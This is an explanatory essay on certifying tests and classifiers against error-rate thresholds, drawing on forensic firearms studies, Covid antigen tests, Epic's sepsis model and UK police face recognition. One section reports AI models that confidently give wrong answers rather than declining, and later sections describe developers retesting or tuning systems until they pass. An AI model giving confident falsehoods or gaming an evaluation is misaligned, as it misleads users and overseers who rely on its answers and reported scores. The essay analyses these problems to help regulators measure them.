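Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, distinguish inconclusives that stem from the examiner from those that stem from the items compared, instead of scoring them all the same way. Suppose eight examiners each compare the same four pairs of bullets, and a quarter of their answers are inconclusive. Differences between examiners explain this result if two of them call every pair inconclusive and the other six never do, but the bullets explain it if all eight call the same pair inconclusive and reach a conclusion on the rest.

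Real results lie between these extremes, so Luby and Kadane calculate what share of the variation comes from examiners:

r = variance among examiners / (variance among examiners + variance among items).

They then count that share of the inconclusives as failures:

failure rate = (errors + r × inconclusives) / all comparisons.

In the FBI–Ames study, examiners saw different bullets, and some judged as few as three pairs from the same gun, so a simple comparison of their inconclusive rates could mislead. Luby and Kadane therefore prefer a model from educational testing. It estimates how readily each examiner reaches a conclusion (θ) and how readily each item allows one (ζ):

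probability of a conclusion = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + ζ)).

The variances of θ and ζ then go into the formula for r. Luby and Kadane applied this to the bullets and to a 2011 study in which 169 fingerprint examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. For bullets, the table covers examiners who sometimes eliminated a gun because of its microscopic marks:

| | Error rate, inconclusives correct | Share of inconclusives due to examiners (r) | Failure rate |
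|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 7% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 37% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 87% | 50.7% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed about which prints were too poor to judge. Firearms examiners disagreed widely about bullets from different guns. Some called every pair inconclusive, while others called few pairs inconclusive. This is useful to know, and no single error rate would reveal it.

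The failure rate is less convincing. Some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun on the basis of microscopic marks alone. When such an examiner compares bullets from two guns of the same model, the only possible answers are "inconclusive" and a false identification. For examiners who never made such an elimination, the false positive rate is 0.4% if inconclusives count as correct and 100% if the tester leaves them out. Luby and Kadane's method gives a failure rate of 25.6% using the simple variances and 99.5% using the model. These examiners called almost everything inconclusive, so there is little variation to divide. They may often have done so because of a laboratory rule instead of their skill or the quality of the bullet.

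The method also measures disagreement, not accuracy. If every examiner were too cautious about the same bullets, it would attribute their caution to the bullets. Whoever designs the test could also lower the failure rate by adding some very easy and some hopeless pairs, because that would increase the variance among items. A regulator should therefore be wary of using the method as a pass mark.

In the invited commentary *‘Inconclusives’*, Biedermann (2026) welcomes the attention to patterns but asks how a share of the inconclusives can be potential errors if no individual inconclusive is one. Luby and Kadane use the term "failure rate" to avoid this problem, but Biedermann doubts that courts will know how to use the distinction.

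### Publishing every outcome

Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the whole table of outcomes instead of looking for the right error rate. They imagine two methods, each with a 1% false positive rate and a 1% false negative rate. The first gives no answer for 10% of true matches and 40% of non-matches, and the second has those two rates reversed. An inconclusive result from the first method is therefore evidence of different sources, while one from the second is equally strong evidence of the same source.

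The full table lets anyone calculate a likelihood ratio for each possible answer, as Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*. For the FBI–Ames bullets, the ratios are:

| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns | Likelihood ratio for same gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.7% | 109 |
| Inconclusive, some agreement | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 |
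| Inconclusive, neutral | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 |
| Elimination | 2.9% | 33.8% | 0.09 |

An inconclusive that leaned towards a different gun was almost as strong evidence as an elimination. One that leaned towards the same gun was not useful evidence, since it was about equally common whether the guns were the same or different. Guyll and colleagues also found that inconclusives pointed towards different guns, and they advise prosecutors to disclose them to the defence. This does not hold in every field, since in the fingerprint study prints from the same finger were 2.2 times as likely to get no conclusion as prints from different fingers.

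The table also makes much of the dispute over scoring unnecessary. A juror who hears that an examiner identified the defendant's gun needs to know how often examiners would do so if the bullet came from another gun. That figure is 0.70%, provided that examiners behave in real cases as they did in the study. For a defendant who hopes an examination will clear their gun, the relevant figure is 66.2%, which is how often examiners failed to eliminate the wrong gun.

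Biedermann objects that any such figure describes the average examiner's statement, not the marks on the bullet. A clear mark and a poor one get the same ratio if both lead to an identification. Biedermann would replace the three answers with a likelihood ratio for the marks themselves, which would remove the problem of inconclusives. That may be the best solution for software that already computes a score, but it does not help a court that has only an examiner's opinion.

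### What courts have done

Examiners and prosecutors have used the FBI–Ames error rates to argue for admitting firearms evidence, according to *A call for open science in forensics*. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), a murder case, an examiner told the jury that bullets from the scene came from the defendant's revolver. The Supreme Court of Maryland held, four to three, that the trial judge should not have allowed such an unqualified statement and that the examiner could say only whether the marks were consistent with that gun. The majority did not decide how to score inconclusives, but it treated the unresolved dispute as one reason to doubt the low published rates.

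The Oregon Court of Appeals went further in *State v. Adams* (2025), holding that the state had not shown the examiners' usual method to be scientifically valid, largely because each examiner decides subjectively how much agreement is enough for a match.

Maryland's remedy addresses overstatement but discards information. "Consistent with" could describe an identification, which has a likelihood ratio of 109 in the FBI–Ames data, or an inconclusive result with some agreement, which has a ratio of about 1. A jury would learn more from the examiner's answer and the table of outcomes. Undark (2026) reports that critics are preparing responses to a further analysis that Scurich published in 2025.

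### AI models that guess

AI developers face the same choice when they test whether a model knows facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures what it calls the "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

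*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on the AA-Omniscience test. The same firm's report on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), gives a rate of 4% for that model's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

Plain accuracy takes no account of this difference, because it treats "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as equally wrong. Suppose two models have these hallucination rates, and that the one that guesses more also knows more. The numbers of correct answers here are invented:

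| Per 1,000 questions | Model with a 59% rate | Model with a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 400 |
| Wrong | 295 | 24 |
| Declined | 205 | 576 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 63% | 94% |

The first model is more accurate, giving 100 more correct answers than the second, but it also gives 271 more wrong ones. The second is therefore better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than 0.37 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A student preparing for a quiz might prefer the first model, but a pharmacist checking a dose should prefer the second.

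An accuracy threshold also encourages developers to make models guess, because declining scores zero while even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a test gives one point for each correct answer and deducts w points for each wrong one, a guess raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w / (1 + w). With a deduction of three points, a model should decline unless it is at least 75% sure. This cutoff is equivalent to the threshold probability in decision analysis, so a regulator can set the deduction according to the harm a wrong answer would do.

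The hallucination rate would be a poor pass mark on its own. A model that declines every question gets the best possible score, 0%. A model that knows more can also score worse, because the rate's denominator includes only wrong and declined answers. If one model answers 800 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 100, its hallucination rate is 50%. A model that answers 400 correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 500 has a rate of 17%, even though it makes just as many errors and gives half as many correct answers.

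### What a specification has to state

A regulator can prevent most of this confusion by requiring developers to report how often the system gives no answer at the operating threshold in use, separately for cases that are actually positive and actually negative. Each error rate should come with its denominator, so that readers can tell whether it includes unanswered cases. The IDx-DR trial reported separately how many patients got a result. Regulators can also limit abstention directly, as China's standard for chatbots does by capping refusals of legitimate questions at 5%.

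The overall abstention rate is not enough, because a system may abstain mainly on the cases that matter. Imagine a system that examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and gives no answer for 50, an abstention rate of only 5%. Suppose 40 of those 50 have the disease. If the system finds 57 of the other 60 patients who have it, its developer can advertise a sensitivity of 95%, although the system has found only 57% of all the patients with the disease.

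Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the 50 people without an answer. If the clinic sends them home, 43 of the 100 ill patients go undetected. If a doctor examines them and detects 90% of the ill patients among them, the clinic detects 93 of the 100 but uses 50 appointments. The specification should therefore set out who handles these cases and how quickly, and the regulator should test the system and the doctor together.

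## How much testing it takes to show that a threshold is met

A system's error rate on a sample of test cases may differ from its true error rate, so a system that falls short of the threshold can pass by chance, and one that meets it can fail. How often this happens depends on the sample size and on what the regulator requires the result to show.

### What 27 out of 30 shows

The US government's 2020 check on antibody tests allowed as few as 30 positive samples and set a 90% minimum for sensitivity, so a test could meet that minimum by detecting 27 of 30 positive samples.

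A score of 27 gives a 95% confidence interval for true sensitivity of about 73% to 98%. A test that detects 73% of cases would score 27 or more about once in 40 attempts, and one that detects 98% would score 27 or less about as rarely. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass 12% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would fail 35% of the time.

A stricter regulator could require the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. With a one-sided 95% bound, a test whose true sensitivity is 90% or less has at most a 5% chance of passing. The two rules give very different results:

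| Samples | What must reach 90% | Score needed | Passes if truly 80% | Passes if truly 90% | Passes if truly 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Best estimate | 27 | 12% | 65% | 94% |
| 30 | Lower bound | 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 21% |
| 200 | Best estimate | 180 | Under 0.1% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 200 | Lower bound | 188 | Almost never | 3% | 80% |

With 30 samples, the stricter rule keeps out bad tests but also rejects about four in five tests with a sensitivity of 95%. A regulator that wants the lower bound to pass therefore has to ask for more samples. If p₀ is the minimum and p₁ is the sensitivity the developer expects, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

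n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

Showing that a system meets a minimum sensitivity of 90% takes about 183 positive cases if its true sensitivity is 95%. If its true sensitivity is 92%, it takes about 1,300, because a smaller gap is harder to detect.

The EU's minimums for blood tests apply to the measured rate. A syphilis test can miss one of 200 positive samples and meet the 99.5% minimum for sensitivity, but that result shows with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is above about 97.6%. To show 99.5% with the same confidence, the maker would need to test 598 positive samples without a miss.

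### The rule of three

The 598 comes from a simple calculation that applies to any system that completes a test without failing. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

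Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a small value p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials in total if one failure occurs.

A system has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. One that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate does so 74% of the time.

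### Failure rates borrowed from aviation

By the same rule, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A million cars driving an hour a day would take more than eight years to accumulate those hours, and the developer could not change the software during that time.

The method that Levy and Perl propose needs far more. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence in advance, but they do not give the answer. Rearranging the formula for the margin gives

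n = ln(1/α) / (2 × margin²) = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸.

A camera taking 30 images a second would need over two billion years to collect that many. Even then, the system would pass only if its estimated failure rate were zero, because the margin would equal the limit. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare. Under it, cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images, while under the rule of three, cutting the limit to a tenth takes only ten times as many trials.

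Engineers can argue that a system has a very low failure rate without testing that rate directly if they build the system from parts they can test. Suppose an aircraft has three units that can each do the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁹, and about 3,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough to support each unit's failure rate. The argument depends heavily on independence. If one in 1,000 of a unit's failures has a cause that disables all three, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher.

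For software, aviation relies on development assurance instead, but inspectors cannot review a neural network's weights as they would ordinary code. Levy and Perl note that mathematical proofs exist for small networks but become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

A regulator that sets a 10⁻⁹ pass mark for a neural network is therefore using aviation's number without most of the evidence that supports it. The regulator could instead set a limit that tests can verify, such as one failure in 100,000 trials, and require independent safeguards to cover the remaining risk. Levy and Perl describe one such safeguard, a monitor that moves a vehicle to a safe state when conditions go outside the certified range. The regulator would still have to check that the monitor and the network do not fail together.

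### When thousands of trials count as 37

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, but test cases often share a source. In the FBI–Ames study of firearms examiners, the cartridge cases came from only 37 guns. Monson and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 0.93% for these, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55% to 1.57%. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues calculated that the interval should extend above 18%, because some guns may leave more misleading marks than others.

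The argument is close to the rule of three, applied to guns. Suppose 9.4% of all guns leave marks that mislead every examiner. A sample of 37 guns would have a 2.6% chance (0.906³⁷) of including none of them, which is just too high to rule out the 9.4% figure at the usual significance level. A comparison between different guns would go wrong if either gun were misleading, so about 18% of such comparisons would go wrong.

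This is a worst case, and guns that mislead every examiner are implausible. But some guns are harder to judge than others. Among 27 Beretta pistols of the same model, the share of different-gun comparisons that examiners correctly eliminated ranged from 26% for one pistol to 86% for another. In another study, 60% of the examiners who reached a conclusion about one pair of different guns wrongly declared a match, although the researchers had made the test hard and showed only images of one type of mark. The true upper limit is probably well below 18% but above 1.57%.

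The same problem affects tests of AI. A test on ten thousand skin photographs from three hospitals still samples only three hospitals. Cuellar and colleagues point out that the FDA offers free software for calculating sample sizes when several readers judge the same cases, so testers can plan for this.

### Volunteers and missing answers

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval even if the study tests the wrong group. If examiners who volunteer err 1% of the time and the rest err 5% of the time, testing more volunteers only gives a more precise estimate of the volunteers' 1%.

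In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2022) found that every black-box study they knew of relied on volunteers. The FBI–Ames study also required participants to belong to the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) and to work in an accredited public laboratory. Khan and Carriquiry checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a legal database and found that only 38.3% were both AFTE members and public employees. The 60 were not a random sample either, but they show that the study would have excluded many experts who testify in court.

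The excluded examiners may make more errors than those tested. The FBI–Ames study recruited only in the United States. In a study of palm prints, examiners employed outside the country made half of the false positives, although they were only 18.1% of participants. Comparing palm prints is a different skill, so this is only indirect evidence about firearms examiners.

Many volunteers also fail to finish. Khan and Carriquiry collected these figures:

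| Study | Volunteers who answered nothing | Comparisons the others left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (2011) | 33.5% | 0.2% |
| Palm prints (2021) | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| Footwear (2020) | 33.0% | 9.6% |
| FBI–Ames, bullets | At least 32.4% | 35.6% |

The FBI–Ames figure covers every stage of the study. The published false positive rate for bullets comes from comparisons of bullets from different guns, and Khan and Carriquiry estimate that at least 17.9% of the answers for those comparisons were missing.

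Missing answers do little harm if they are random, but examiners may skip the comparisons they find hardest. In the palm-print study, examiners employed outside the United States made up 19.2% of those who gave their background but 28.6% of those who left more than half their comparisons blank. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other groups with higher error rates did not, so the evidence is weak.

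To show how much missing answers could matter, Khan and Carriquiry simulated 173 examiners, ten of whom were wrong on more than half of their comparisons. The examiners left blank 87% of the comparisons they would have gotten wrong. A study of these examiners would have reported a false positive rate of 0.7%, the same rate the FBI–Ames study reported, when the true rate was 3.6%.

However, the FBI–Ames researchers later released data that did not fit this simulation, since all the false positives came from examiners who had left nothing blank. The missing answers also seem unlikely to push the overall rate above the 5% limit proposed by PCAST. If 17.9% of answers were missing, about a quarter of them would have to be false positives for that to happen. But an overall rate of 1% or 2% would not be surprising. It would be 1.8% if the missing answers were wrong ten times as often as the others.

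Test cases can go missing from a study of an AI system. When they do, a regulator can require a worst-case calculation, like the one in the IDx-DR trial that counted every patient without a full grading as an error.

*Data Simulation for Firearms Validity Studies*, work in progress on Cuellar's website, distinguishes flaws that analysts may be able to repair from flaws that damage the data themselves. Analysts can sometimes adjust for missing answers if researchers publish which comparisons they assigned to each examiner, but they cannot determine from any reanalysis how examiners who were never in the study would have performed.

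### The examiners' reply

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies of firearms examination and found serious flaws in all of them. None had calculated in advance how many guns and examiners it needed, none had shown that its sample was representative, and none had calculated a valid confidence interval. They conclude that examiners' error rates remain unknown. (One of the four has worked as an expert witness for the defence, as the paper discloses.)

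AFTE had already answered several of these criticisms in 2023, in its response to the Maryland court's ruling in *Abruquah*. It argues that multiple black-box studies have found similarly low error rates, and that a blind study, in which examiners did not know which cases were tests, found no errors. It calls it "speculation" that examiners do better when they know they are being tested. Answers in these studies are usually anonymous, so examiners might take less care than in real cases.

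Some of this is persuasive. The FBI–Ames study used difficult samples and did not let a second examiner check the first one's conclusions, so its error rates could be higher than those in some laboratories. But agreement among studies is weak evidence when they all recruit volunteers, because they may share the same bias. The rule of three also limits what can be concluded from the blind study, since even 100 blind comparisons of different guns without a false positive would rule out only false positive rates above about 3%.

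Later evidence from the same laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, suggests that examiners do behave differently when they know they are being tested. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes how the laboratory mixed mock cases in with real ones and gave a gift card to examiners who spotted them. A 2025 analysis found that examiners called 56.4% of the mock cases they spotted inconclusive, compared with 39.3% of those they did not spot. Only a few examiners spotted any, and the features that revealed a mock case might also have made it harder to judge. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old. The journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation into concerns about it.

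More inconclusive answers do not necessarily mean fewer false positives. In simulations on Cuellar's website, making the simulated examiners more cautious raised inconclusives from 11.4% to 20.0% but left the false positive rate at 3.3%, because the extra inconclusives replaced correct answers. Real examiners might behave differently, but the Houston data are too few to show whether they do.

Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, argue that a study with one of these flaws can still contribute to a larger body of evidence if other studies avoid that flaw. They agree with Cuellar and colleagues that the existing studies do not appear to have done so. Their position seems fair. The studies show that many examiners can do much better than guessing, but they cannot show that the whole profession meets a 1% or 2% limit.

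### Trying until something passes

A developer can also pass a test by taking it repeatedly. A test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a 12% chance of scoring 27 out of 30. If its maker can try again with 30 fresh samples each time, the chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.123)ᵏ

after k attempts. That is 48% after five attempts and 73% after ten, although the test never improves.

Choosing among many models has the same effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, and submits whichever does best on a 30-sample panel. If the models make independent errors, there is a 93% chance that at least one passes, and the best will typically score 28 out of 30 (93%). On new samples, it would average 80%. Models from one developer usually share many errors, which reduces the inflation, but a regulator that sees only the winning score cannot tell by how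 much.

Requiring the lower confidence bound to meet the threshold reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With 200 samples, a system whose true accuracy is exactly 90% passes this stricter rule only 3% of the time, but it has a 48% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Levy and Perl see an advantage in being able to retrain a system that fails and quickly test it again. Retraining may well improve it, but at 99% confidence, a system that still narrowly misses the requirement could have up to a 39% chance of passing at least once in 50 attempts.

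A regulator can correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of attempts. To keep the overall chance at 5% over 20 attempts, the regulator would set a limit of 0.25% for each attempt. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 597 failure-free trials instead of 299, only about twice as many. But the regulator has to know how many attempts the developer made, including any private attempts on the same test cases.

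Sealed test sets make it harder for developers to tune a system to the test. The regulator or an independent laboratory keeps the cases secret, runs the system itself and reports only whether it passed. If developers could see which cases the system got wrong, they could train the next version on them. Even an overall score lets developers keep whichever changes happen to raise it, so the tester should limit the number of attempts and replace the cases regularly. Sealing the set does not make its cases representative, and a system below the threshold can still pass by chance.

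Pre-registration guards against choices made after the results are in. Before testing, the developer files a plan that fixes the version, the operating threshold, the sample size, the main measure and how missing or inconclusive answers will count. Cuellar and colleagues note that US and European guidance already calls for such a plan before a clinical trial starts, and they recommend that independent researchers review the plans for firearms studies too. For AI, the regulator should also publish every registered attempt, including failures, so that buyers can tell whether a system passed on its first attempt or its twentieth.

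## Whether test results hold in use and for every group

A sealed, pre-registered test shows how a system performs on cases like those in the test. The system's users may bring different cases, a difference researchers call distribution shift. How much of the certification still holds depends on what has changed.

Sometimes the condition is rarer or more common in use than it was in the test, but people with it and people without it are each as easy to recognise as before. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, and anyone who knows the new base rate can recalculate the predictive values.

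The cases can also become harder or easier, which epidemiologists call a spectrum effect. Suppose a system finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is an average:

sensitivity = share severe × 95% + share mild × 60%.

A system has a sensitivity of 88% in a test where 80% of the ill patients have severe disease. Its sensitivity drops to 70.5% in a clinic where only 30% of the ill patients have severe disease, even though it recognises severe cases and milder cases as well as it did in the test.

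Finally, the link between inputs and outcomes can change. A pattern of blood results that used to indicate an infection might become a common side effect of a new drug. The 95% and the 60% are then out of date themselves, and nobody can work out the new figures from the old test.

| What changes | Sensitivity and specificity | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | Stay the same | Recalculate predictive values from the new base rate |
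| Difficulty of cases | Usually change | Recalculate, if the test reported easy and hard cases separately |
| Link between inputs and outcomes | Usually change, by an unknown amount | Test again |

### A rapid Covid test in Liverpool

The Innova test, which Britain bought for mass testing in 2020, detects viral protein on a swab. Peto and colleagues (2021) evaluated it for the government in *Rapid antigen detection for SARS-CoV-2 by lateral flow assay*. The test detected 78.8% of infections when laboratory scientists ran it, 73% when trained health workers did, and 58% when self-taught members of the public did. These were different groups of patients, so skill may not explain the whole gap. The test's false positive rate was 0.3%.

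In November 2020 the government offered the test to everyone in Liverpool, with or without symptoms. *Performance of the Innova SARS-CoV-2 antigen rapid lateral flow test in the Liverpool asymptomatic testing pilot* (García-Fiñana, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared it with PCR, a laboratory method that detects much smaller amounts of virus. Among 5,504 people without symptoms who had valid results from both tests, Innova found 28 of 70 infections, a sensitivity of 40%. It wrongly flagged only three of the other 5,434 people.

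Most of the misses were people with little virus:

| Viral load (RNA copies per millilitre) | Infected people | Found by Innova |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | 11 | 10 (91%) |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 25 | 15 (60%) |
| Under 10,000 | 34 | 3 (9%) |

If 60% of the infected people had been in the top row, 30% in the middle one and 10% in the bottom one, the same detection rates would have given a sensitivity of about 73%. A difference in viral loads could therefore explain most of the gap between the laboratory and Liverpool results, though each row has too few cases to be sure.

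Supporters of the test, including the epidemiologist Michael Mina, replied that PCR also detects people who are no longer infectious, and that a test meant to stop transmission should not have to find them. This is a reasonable argument for a different target condition, and it would make the relevant figure closer to 10 out of 11, though a sample that small is compatible with anything from 59% to nearly 100%. But the argument doesn't make 78.8% an accurate description of what the test would do in Liverpool. A positive result there was right about 90% of the time, but 42 infected people were told they were negative, which mattered a good deal if they were about to visit a care home.

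### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its own documents, Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

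At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The definition of sepsis probably explains part of the lower area under the curve. Epic had relied on billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, so the two sets of figures partly measure different tasks. A different base rate cannot explain the gap, because the area does not depend on the base rate. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it, but tuning the operating threshold could not have raised the area. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic released a revised model with a more standard definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first.

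Epic's model did not have to pass a regulator, so it is weak evidence about devices that did. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them had been recalled, a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

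The failure rate could be higher than 6%, because a recall requires somebody to notice a fault, and a device that misses more cases than it did in its trial may never prompt one. Studies like the German one of IDx-DR, which counted how many patients got a result, are better evidence about a particular device, but few devices have such a study.

### PCAST's limits for DNA mixtures

PCAST wrote in its addendum that the problems used in a test "define the specific bounds" within which a method is valid. Its main example was software that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people by calculating a likelihood ratio for whether a particular person contributed. PCAST judged that the published tests supported the software for mixtures of three people in which the person of interest had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. It found little testing outside that approximate range.

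A New York murder case in 2016 showed why the range matters. Two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave different results on whether the defendant had contributed about 1% of the DNA in a sample. The judge excluded the evidence because nobody had tested the programs enough on such samples. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because the mathematics of likelihood ratios made it impossible for the software to wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST disagreed, and it was surely right. Bayes' rule is sound, but the software also relies on assumptions about how DNA profiles behave when there is very little DNA, and those assumptions can be wrong.

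Deciding what counts as inside the range is harder. Some studies of four- and five-person mixtures made all their samples from a few sets of people, or even one. A mixture's difficulty depends on how much the contributors' DNA overlaps, so many samples from one set of people cover very little of that variation. One group of respondents also pointed out that a sample can be difficult because the DNA is scarce or degraded, even when few people contributed. A mixture could therefore be within the limits on two measures and well outside them on a third.

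The design of a test can also make it unlike real use. In some older firearms studies, the gun that fired each bullet was always among the options, so examiners could pick the closest match. In a real case, the right gun may not be among those examined. PCAST found that these studies had underestimated false positives and inconclusives by a factor of more than 100.

### Police face recognition in the United Kingdom

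British police compare images of suspects, often from security cameras, with a national database of custody photographs to find similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software used for these searches and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers from six groups.

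A false positive here is a search for someone who is not in the database that still returns at least one face above the operating threshold. The rates varied enormously:

| Operating threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
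| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| **Everyone** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| **True matches found** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a regulator looking at the overall figures would see a system that found 99% of true matches and had a false positive rate of 2.7%. For Black women, the false positive rate was nearly 10%, about a hundred times the rate for white women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found 98% of true matches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Both settings treated the groups unequally, but the errors harm different people. The police lose a lead when the software misses a match, whereas a false match can make a suspect of someone whose only connection to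 the crime is an old custody photograph.

The person wrongly returned by a face search is often from the same group as the person searched for, so which groups are wrongly returned also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70 and with searches following the pattern of arrests, Asian men would be about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the top faces wrongly returned. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the top faces wrongly returned.

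It is unclear which threshold police use in practice. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports only that the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the test, the software achieved that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, but not at 0.85.

Real use is also harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, although the lighting was often uneven. The national database also has about 19 million images, a hundred times as many as the test, and each is another chance of a false match. If every image added the same independent risk, a 2.7% false positive rate would grow to about 94%. That estimate is too high, because false matches cluster on faces that look alike and the real database probably has a smaller share of the worst-affected groups. But the true rate could easily be well above 2.7%.

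### What the police and government did

Police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs' national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

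Most of the leads the police lost would have been wrong if the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the test, finding 91.9% of true matches with no false positives. In that case, about 15% of searches were for someone in the database, and around 41 of the original 56 possible matches per 100 searches contained only the wrong people. The police could fairly answer that a blurred image gives even a true match a low score, so many of the lost leads were good. Settling this would require a record of how often the extra faces turned out to be the right person.

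The ICO, the data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office but heard about the bias only the week before the results came out in December 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said it seemed clear that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards". Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says its later versions have much less bias.

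The Home Office answered that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match, and that officers must find other evidence before acting. It also asked the police inspectorate to check. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectors' November 2026 report. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and that some acted without enough further checks. Users had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. The case for keeping a low threshold therefore depended on human checks that were not reliable.

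The government has bought different software for a new national service. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the software has settings with no significant variation between groups. Forces will be able to use it from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The same document promises a law requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force using a system.

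### Benchmarks and ordinary work

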